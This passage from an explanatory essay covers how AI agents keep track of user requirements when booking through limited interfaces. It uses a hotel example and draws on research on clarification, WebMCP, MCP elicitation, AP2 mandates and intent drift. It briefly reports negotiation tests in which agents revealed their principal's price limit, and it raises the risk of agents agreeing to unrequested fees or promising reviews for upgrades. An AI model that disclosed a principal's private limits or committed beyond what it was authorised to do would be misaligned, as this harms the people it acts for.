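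An agent can reach a correct final answer without asking well. On one set of incomplete requests, CLEAT answered 48% correctly but resolved every missing point in only 35%. The three training methods used small models (at most 9 billion parameters), so it isn't clear how much they would improve the strongest current models.

### Gaps that nobody deleted

In most of these tests, a researcher created the gap by deleting a fact from the instruction. Pu and colleagues acknowledge that the gaps in LHAW exist only in the prompt. AM-Bench also changes tool descriptions and the information tools return. For example, one version of a sales-report task leaves out which source to trust and how to submit the report, much like a hotel API that doesn't define what "accessible" covers.

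Few, if any, of the gaps arise because the interface can't express something the user said. If an interface has no field for "quiet", the agent may need to ask whether quiet matters more than distance, even though the request was clear. CIGAsk's training would deduct 0.3 for that question, because its labels describe the request and not what the agent finds when it tries to carry it out.

The simulated users also have the answer to any relevant question. In LHAW the user has the deleted text, in Matsnev's tests the software returns the whole original request, and in the three training methods the user has the hidden goal. A real user may not know about the steps at the hotel, or whether their mother can manage a bath.

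An agent trained with such users learns that a good question always gets a good answer. A more realistic simulated user would sometimes reply "I don't know". The agent would then have to decide whether to ask the mother, phone the hotel, or choose a room with a walk-in shower to be safe.

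## Wider interfaces and a record of intent kept beside the call

If a user tells the agent that their mother can't climb into a bath, the agent may still have to book the hotel through a form with no field for that requirement. The site's owner could add a field, or the agent could keep its own list of requirements and check every call and every hotel against it. Adding fields depends on thousands of site owners, but an agent's developer can adopt the list alone.

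### Interfaces built for agents

Lù and colleagues want websites to offer an "agentic web interface" alongside the pages they show to people. They deliberately provide no prototype, because they expect researchers, site developers and users to work out the design together. Instead they give six principles:

- Standardised: the same actions work the same way on every site.
- Human-centric: the user can pause the agent and change the task partway through.
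- Safe: access controls and other defences protect users and sites.
- Optimal representations: the agent receives what it needs without clutter, and can specify the type of information it wants, such as images at a certain resolution.
- Efficient to host: agents don't add to the site's computing load.
- Developer-friendly: the interface fits the site's existing systems.

With such an interface, the agent could fetch a small photograph of the hotel's entrance without loading the whole gallery, and the user could interrupt to say that two steps are fine. But none of the principles requires a site to accept everything a user might want to specify. A standard set of hotel filters would probably include star ratings and breakfast long before it included the number of steps on the way to the bed.

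Wang, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *From Human Interfaces to Agent Interfaces*, propose that every function an agent can call should have an explicit contract stating its inputs, outputs, constraints, side effects and ways of failing. The contract for a hotel search would have to state what happens when the search doesn't recognise "step-free". The paper is conceptual and leaves open how much each function should do. A single function for booking an accessible room would be too coarse for the mother, but an agent might struggle to plan with separate functions for steps, lifts, handrails and door widths.

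### Making existing controls readable

Other researchers have tried improving the pages people already use. Gao (2026), in *A Design System for Agent-Friendly Interfaces*, introduces Affora, a set of design rules and ready-made components for pages that people and agents share. Gao first built sixty page components, such as menus, sliders and date pickers, in plain HTML (the basic language of web pages) and with eight popular component libraries. Agents completed 91% of tasks with plain HTML and 68% to 87% with the libraries. They tended to fail when options appeared only after a click, or when the page's code didn't show what a control was for or what state it was in.

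In a repair experiment, correcting how the code described the controls raised success from 43% to 67%. Also making the available choices and current state explicit raised it to 90%.

Affora and a separate file of written instructions can both supply missing information. On one set of tasks, agents succeeded in all 60 attempts with Affora and all 60 with the file, compared with 46 of 60 with the original pages and 45 of 60 with extra accessibility markup.

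On sites that Gao had not designed, Affora helped only where its rules covered an existing fault. In one administration program, agents' success rate at finding things behind misleading labels rose from 23% to 64%, but their success rate with things already in view hardly changed. On an imitation shop, agents succeeded in 9 of 117 attempts both with and without the published rules. After Gao added a rule for the option buttons that the shop's code hid, they succeeded in 80 of 117. The tests used smaller GPT-5.6 models on low reasoning settings, so the strongest models may need less help.

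In the hotel example, Affora could reduce translation loss by helping an agent notice a "ground floor" option inside a closed menu, but it can't let the agent select "quiet" on a site that has no such option.

### Tools and questions written by the site

WebMCP, a proposed addition to web browsers, would let a site supply agents with functions to call. Chrome for Developers (2026) invited sites to join a public trial in June, so that agents no longer have to guess what a button or field is for. PPC Land's *Chrome 149 origin trial puts WebMCP in developers' hands at last* explains that developers can offer new functions or annotate their existing forms. An annotated booking form would still carry the city, dates and price. A new function could also accept `max_steps: 2` and `refundable_until: 2027-03-09`, but only if somebody at the site thought to include those parameters and had the data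 to support them.

WebMCP is still experimental. According to The Drop Times' *Google Details WebMCP Origin Trial for Chrome 149 With DevTools Support*, it works only in an open browser tab or an equivalent window inside an app. The Web Machine Learning Community Group's draft, *WebMCP*, is not an official web standard or on the formal track to become one. Minutes from W3C (2026), the web's main standards body, show that in August its architecture group had not yet delivered its review, and that the review file still listed support from multiple stakeholders as missing. Microsoft's *WebMCP* page gave 17 November 2026 as the end of its own trial.

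The Model Context Protocol lets a service ask the user questions in the middle of a task, a feature it calls elicitation. In the version released in July 2026, a service that needs an answer replies to a call with "input_required" and its questions (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The agent's software puts the questions to the user, then repeats the call with the answers attached. Supabase, a database company, plans to use this to have users confirm the cost of a new project or a command that would delete data. The Agent Client Protocol settled on the same approach that month (*Elicitation stabilized*, 2026).

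Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation* (2026) restricts these questions to simple forms with text, numbers, yes/no answers and lists of options. Passwords and payment details have to go through a separate web page. Users can decline or dismiss a form and must be able to review their answers before sending them. A hotel service could use a list to ask whether a refund or step-free access matters more, and a text box could let the user write "two steps but not a flight".

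But the service writes the questions, so it will mostly ask about things it already has fields for. If its only question about access is "accessible: yes/no", the user faces the same bad choice the agent faced. The form may also arrive with answers filled in, and a user in a hurry could send "access needs: none" without noticing. An agent that writes its own questions doesn't have these limits.

Lù and colleagues also complained that the protocol let every service choose its own parameters, which it still does. One hotel site might use `step_free` and another `level_access`. Their other complaint was that the protocol did not keep track of earlier results, so an agent had to request a whole list again to get it sorted by price. The July 2026 release partly addresses this second problem by recommending that the service return a reference to its stored results, which the agent passes back in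 the next call.

### Signed mandates

Payment protocols go further and record what the user authorised. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced in September 2025, lets a user sign instructions that an agent can present to a seller. In an early AP2 example, the "intent mandate" includes the shopper's request as free text, "I'd like some cool red shoes in my size", along with fields for permitted sellers and products, an expiry time and whether the purchase must be refundable.

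Version 0.2 replaces this with two mandates, one for what the agent may buy and one for how it may pay. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* defines two constraints for the purchase, a list of permitted sellers and a list of acceptable items identified by their product codes. The payment constraints include a range for the amount. This is what the two versions could hold of the hotel request:

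| Requirement | Early intent mandate | Version 0.2 mandates |
|---|---|---|
| At most £120 a night | Free text | A maximum of £360 for the stay |
| Refundable | A yes/no field | Only by listing refundable rooms |
| Three nights from 9 March | Free text | Only by listing rooms on those dates |
| Steps, noise, distance and bath | Free text | Only by listing suitable rooms |

The early mandate could hold the user's whole message, but ordinary software can't check that a room is "somewhere quiet". A version 0.2 mandate can hold much less, but parties other than the agent must check its constraints. The seller checks the constraints on the purchase, and the card provider and the payment network, if one is involved, check those on the payment. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* requires them to use conventional code for these checks instead of a language model.

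The product list is useful because, in the terms of the set model, it can state the acceptable outcomes exactly by naming each one. Suppose the agent spends an evening reading listings and emailing hotels, and finds five suitable rooms. The user signs a mandate that names those five, and the agent books whichever is still available in the morning. But the agent has to do all the checking before the user signs. The signature proves only that the user approved those five rooms, so a booking will still pass if one of them turns out to have six steps at the front door.

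AP2 allows new kinds of constraint, but whoever adds one has to define its format and an exact way to check it. This would be easy for "at most two steps", but "quiet" might become a decibel limit, and few hotels could supply noise measurements to check against it.

### What the seller learns

A richer interface can also reveal too much. A seller who reads the hotel message learns that the guest has just left hospital and has to stay nearby all week, which gives the seller a good reason not to offer her a discount. A blog post by Chiao quotes the instructions for a sample agent built on the early version of AP2. The agent had to warn the user that the seller would see the mandate, and had to leave out anything the user had said about price, but it could still pass on medical details like these.

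In version 0.2 the price range goes into the payment mandate, which the agent sends to the card provider, the payment network and the seller's payment processor. The agent may reveal only the constraints that each check requires. The £120 limit is therefore safer than the limits in Liu's negotiation tests, where agents often told the other side what their principal would pay. But AP2 lets a seller act as its own payment processor, and such a seller might see the limit.

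The agent can usually send a requirement without its reason. A receptionist can choose a room from "no more than two steps, and a room away from the road" without being told about the mother's knee. Keeping the reason in the agent's own record protects her privacy, but the agent can miss useful information as a result. A receptionist who knew why the steps mattered might add that the lift will be out of order that week.

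### What a narrow interface prevents

A narrow interface can also protect the user. An agent that can only fill in five fields can't agree to a late-arrival fee or promise a good review in return for an upgrade. Lù and colleagues themselves suggest that an agent's interface might offer fewer actions than a human visitor has, and require the user's confirmation before anything destructive.

A wide channel also doesn't guarantee that two agents will understand each other. In *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard*, Yao, Zou and Hawkins (2026) had pairs of models divide shared resources between their private projects. Each model could send up to five free-text messages before both made their purchases. Even when their goals were fully compatible, the pairs reached the best joint result in only 70% of rounds, although each model could find it alone when given all the information. They stuck to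 early proposals, split things equally when another division was better, and lost track of what they had agreed. Pairs that couldn't talk did worse, reaching the best result in only 40% of rounds. The models were Claude 4.5 Sonnet, GPT-5 mini and Qwen 3.5 Flash, so stronger ones may do better.

These results suggest using a wide interface to gather information and a narrow one to make commitments. The agent could ask the hotel anything about the room in ordinary language, then book it with a call that fixes the room, dates, price and cancellation terms.

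### Why would a hotel site bother?

Site owners would have to pay for wider interfaces, and the benefits would go largely to other people's agents. Lù and colleagues reply that owners would gain control over traffic. A site could put agents in a queue so they don't slow pages for human visitors. Coding agents could also do much of the development work.

Some remedies require less work from the owner. Affora improves the page that human visitors already use. *LUMOS* (Thota, 2026) describes a prototype that works without redesigning the interface, because it reads the descriptions of buttons and text boxes that operating systems and browsers already supply to screen readers for blind people. Thota proposes experiments to measure the prototype's benefits but reports no results. The prototype also depends on how well each program describes its controls.

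Customers may also give software companies a reason to widen their interfaces. In the Model Context Protocol's release post, the software company Honeycomb reports that agents make nearly 20% of its monthly interactive queries, so it has good reason to serve them well.

A hotel site's position is different because some of the missing facts are unflattering. A hotel on a main road gains nothing from a noise filter, and a site that earns commission on every booking may not want to annoy its hotels. Such a site might improve its buttons for agents but never add the field the mother needs. For such requirements, the agent will have to rely on its own record.

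### When the user changes the request

An agent that keeps the whole conversation already has a rough record of what the user wants, but that record also includes things the user no longer wants. *When Users Change Their Minds* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "intent drift" for the failure in which requirements the user has replaced or withdrawn still affect what the agent does.

Their test, IntentFlux, starts with tasks that software or a language model can grade, such as programming, mathematics and tool calls. It splits each task into a set of separate goals, $G$, and builds a dialogue in which a simulated user adds, deletes and replaces goals. Replacing goal $g$ with $g'$, for example, gives

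$$G_{t+1} = (G_t \setminus \{g\}) \cup \{g'\}$$

The dialogue always ends with the goals of the original task, so the original grader still works.

The dialogue includes two kinds of outdated information. A variant is a value the user later replaces, as when the hotel user first asks for two nights and then for three. A decoy is a requirement the user later withdraws, such as parking, which the mother won't need if she comes by taxi. The researchers kept a decoy only if following it would change the grade. At the end, the simulated user asks for the answer without restating the request.

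They ran the same 627 tasks at three levels of difficulty, using Gemini 3.5 Flash:

| Difficulty | Variants per dialogue | Decoys per dialogue | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.95 | 0.61 | 0.476 |
| Medium | 1.71 | 1.67 | 0.419 |
| Hard | 2.24 | 2.50 | 0.384 |

The harder dialogues were also longer, averaging 37 turns compared with 13. To test whether length alone made them harder, the researchers gave another model, Qwen3.5-122B, the final request at the start of a dialogue and filled the remaining turns with confirmations that nothing had changed. It scored 0.734, close to the 0.778 it scored when it received the request in a single message. In dialogues of the same length in which the request did change, it scored 0.469.

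Newer and larger models had the same trouble. On a smaller set of 125 tasks, eight models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, earned full marks on 58% to 64% of tasks when they received the final request directly, but on 18% to 26% with the hard dialogues.

The researchers noticed that a common mistake in tool calls after a replacement was putting the new value in the wrong parameter. For example, if a user moved the arrival to 10 March, a hotel agent might change `check_out` instead of `check_in`, which no schema check would catch.

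### A list of what still applies

Zhang and colleagues' remedy, StateForge, keeps an explicit list of the requirements that still apply. After each message from the user, a model called a tracker updates the list and removes conclusions that depended on a requirement the user has dropped. For example, the agent may have rejected a quiet hotel because it was full on the third night. If the user then shortens the stay to two nights, the tracker has to remove that rejection along with the three-night requirement, so that the agent reconsiders the hotel. StateForge puts the updated list just before the user's latest message, and a final check makes sure the answer has the right format.

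These are the results on the 125 tasks at medium difficulty, again with Qwen3.5-122B:

| What the model received | Mean score |
|---|---|
| The changing dialogue | 0.367 |
| A running summary of the dialogue | 0.354 |
| A compacted version of the dialogue | 0.392 |
| The dialogue and StateForge's list | 0.467 |
| The dialogue and a perfectly accurate list | 0.549 |
| Only the final request | 0.778 |

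Ordinary summaries barely helped, perhaps because a summary can preserve both an old value and its replacement. StateForge recovered about a quarter of the loss. The model scored higher with the perfect list, so tracking errors account for some of the remaining loss. Even with that list, though, the model scored far lower than when it was given only the final request, evidently because the old dialogue kept interfering. Giving a fresh agent the list without the dialogue might avoid this, but every test of StateForge kept the dialogue.

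The list itself may not account for all of the improvement. A second run compared StateForge with two simpler recaps that used the same number of model calls and about as much text. StateForge scored 0.428 and the recaps scored 0.403 and 0.441, differences that could easily be due to chance. The evidence supports regularly restating what the user wants, but doesn't show that a structured list works better than a well-written paragraph.

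Having the user restate the request can also help. In 100 tasks with live tools, such as ordering deliveries, the agent scored 0.594 after a dialogue in which the request changed, and 0.720 when the user repeated the final request at the end. The share of tasks with full marks was 19% either way, so the improvement was in partly successful tasks. Under AP2, an agent that will buy something in the user's absence must state its interpretation of the request and get the user's approval, a step that would also suit a hotel booking.

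IntentFlux tests whether an agent knows what the user currently wants, but not whether the agent can get it using a form with only five fields. The list therefore also has to include what the agent sent to the site for each requirement and what the site returned.

### A checklist for the hotel

In this invented example, the agent has updated its list after the physiotherapist's advice and the conversation about baths. It searches by city, dates and price, leaves the "accessible" filter off, and is considering a room at £112 a night.

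| Requirement | Why | What the agent did | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three nights from 9 March | Check-ups that week | Entered the dates and compared them with the checkout page | Sent, then checked |
| At most £120 a night | The user's budget | Entered the limit and confirmed that £112 includes tax | Sent, then checked |
| Money back on cancellation | The surgeon may keep her in | Read the cancellation terms | Checked afterwards |
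| No more than two steps | Knee operation | Emailed the hotel, which reported one step and a lift | Checked afterwards |
| Close to the hospital | Check-ups that week | Measured a 600-metre walk on a map | Checked afterwards |
| No climbing into a bath | Knee operation | Asked the hotel, which confirmed a walk-in shower | Checked afterwards |
| Quiet at night | She sleeps badly | Read reviews and asked for a room at the back | Unverifiable |

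"Sent" is never enough alone, because the site may have dropped the value without an error. So the agent checks the call against the list before sending it, and checks the result against the list afterwards.

The column of reasons can change which rate the agent chooses. Suppose the room is refundable until 7 March. It passes a check for "refundable", but the surgeon may not decide until the morning of the 9th, when the user could no longer get the money back. An agent that sees the reason beside the requirement can reject this rate and look for one that allows cancellation on the 9th.

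Reviews and a promise from the hotel make a quiet night more likely, but nobody can confirm it before the mother sleeps there. The agent should tell the user this before booking: "Everything else checks out, but I can't be sure about noise. Two reviews mention a bar next door that closes at eleven." The user can then decide whether that is good enough.

### What the record leaves out

The list can contain only what the user said or the agent guessed. If nobody thinks of baths, every row can be ticked while the mother still has no way to wash. A user who sees a complete-looking list might also be less likely to think about what is missing. The agent can reduce this risk by marking which items it guessed and showing the user the list before it books. Somebody who reads "no climbing into a bath" may remember that their mother also needs a chair with arms.

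A record can also hold an agent to an early version of a need that is still changing. The user asked for a hotel, and an agent that follows the list rigidly will reject a serviced flat with a lift and a kitchen, which the user might have preferred. Signing makes this worse, because a signed mandate stays the same when the user changes their mind. AP2 reduces the problem by recommending that mandates for absent users expire as soon as the task allows. A seller that can't tell whether a purchase meets the conditions can also return an `unresolved_constraint` error, which brings the user back to approve the final purchase. The agent's own list is easier to change, and the agent can keep the user's original message beside it. When an option doesn't match the list but seems to suit the reasons behind it, the agent can ask the user about that option.
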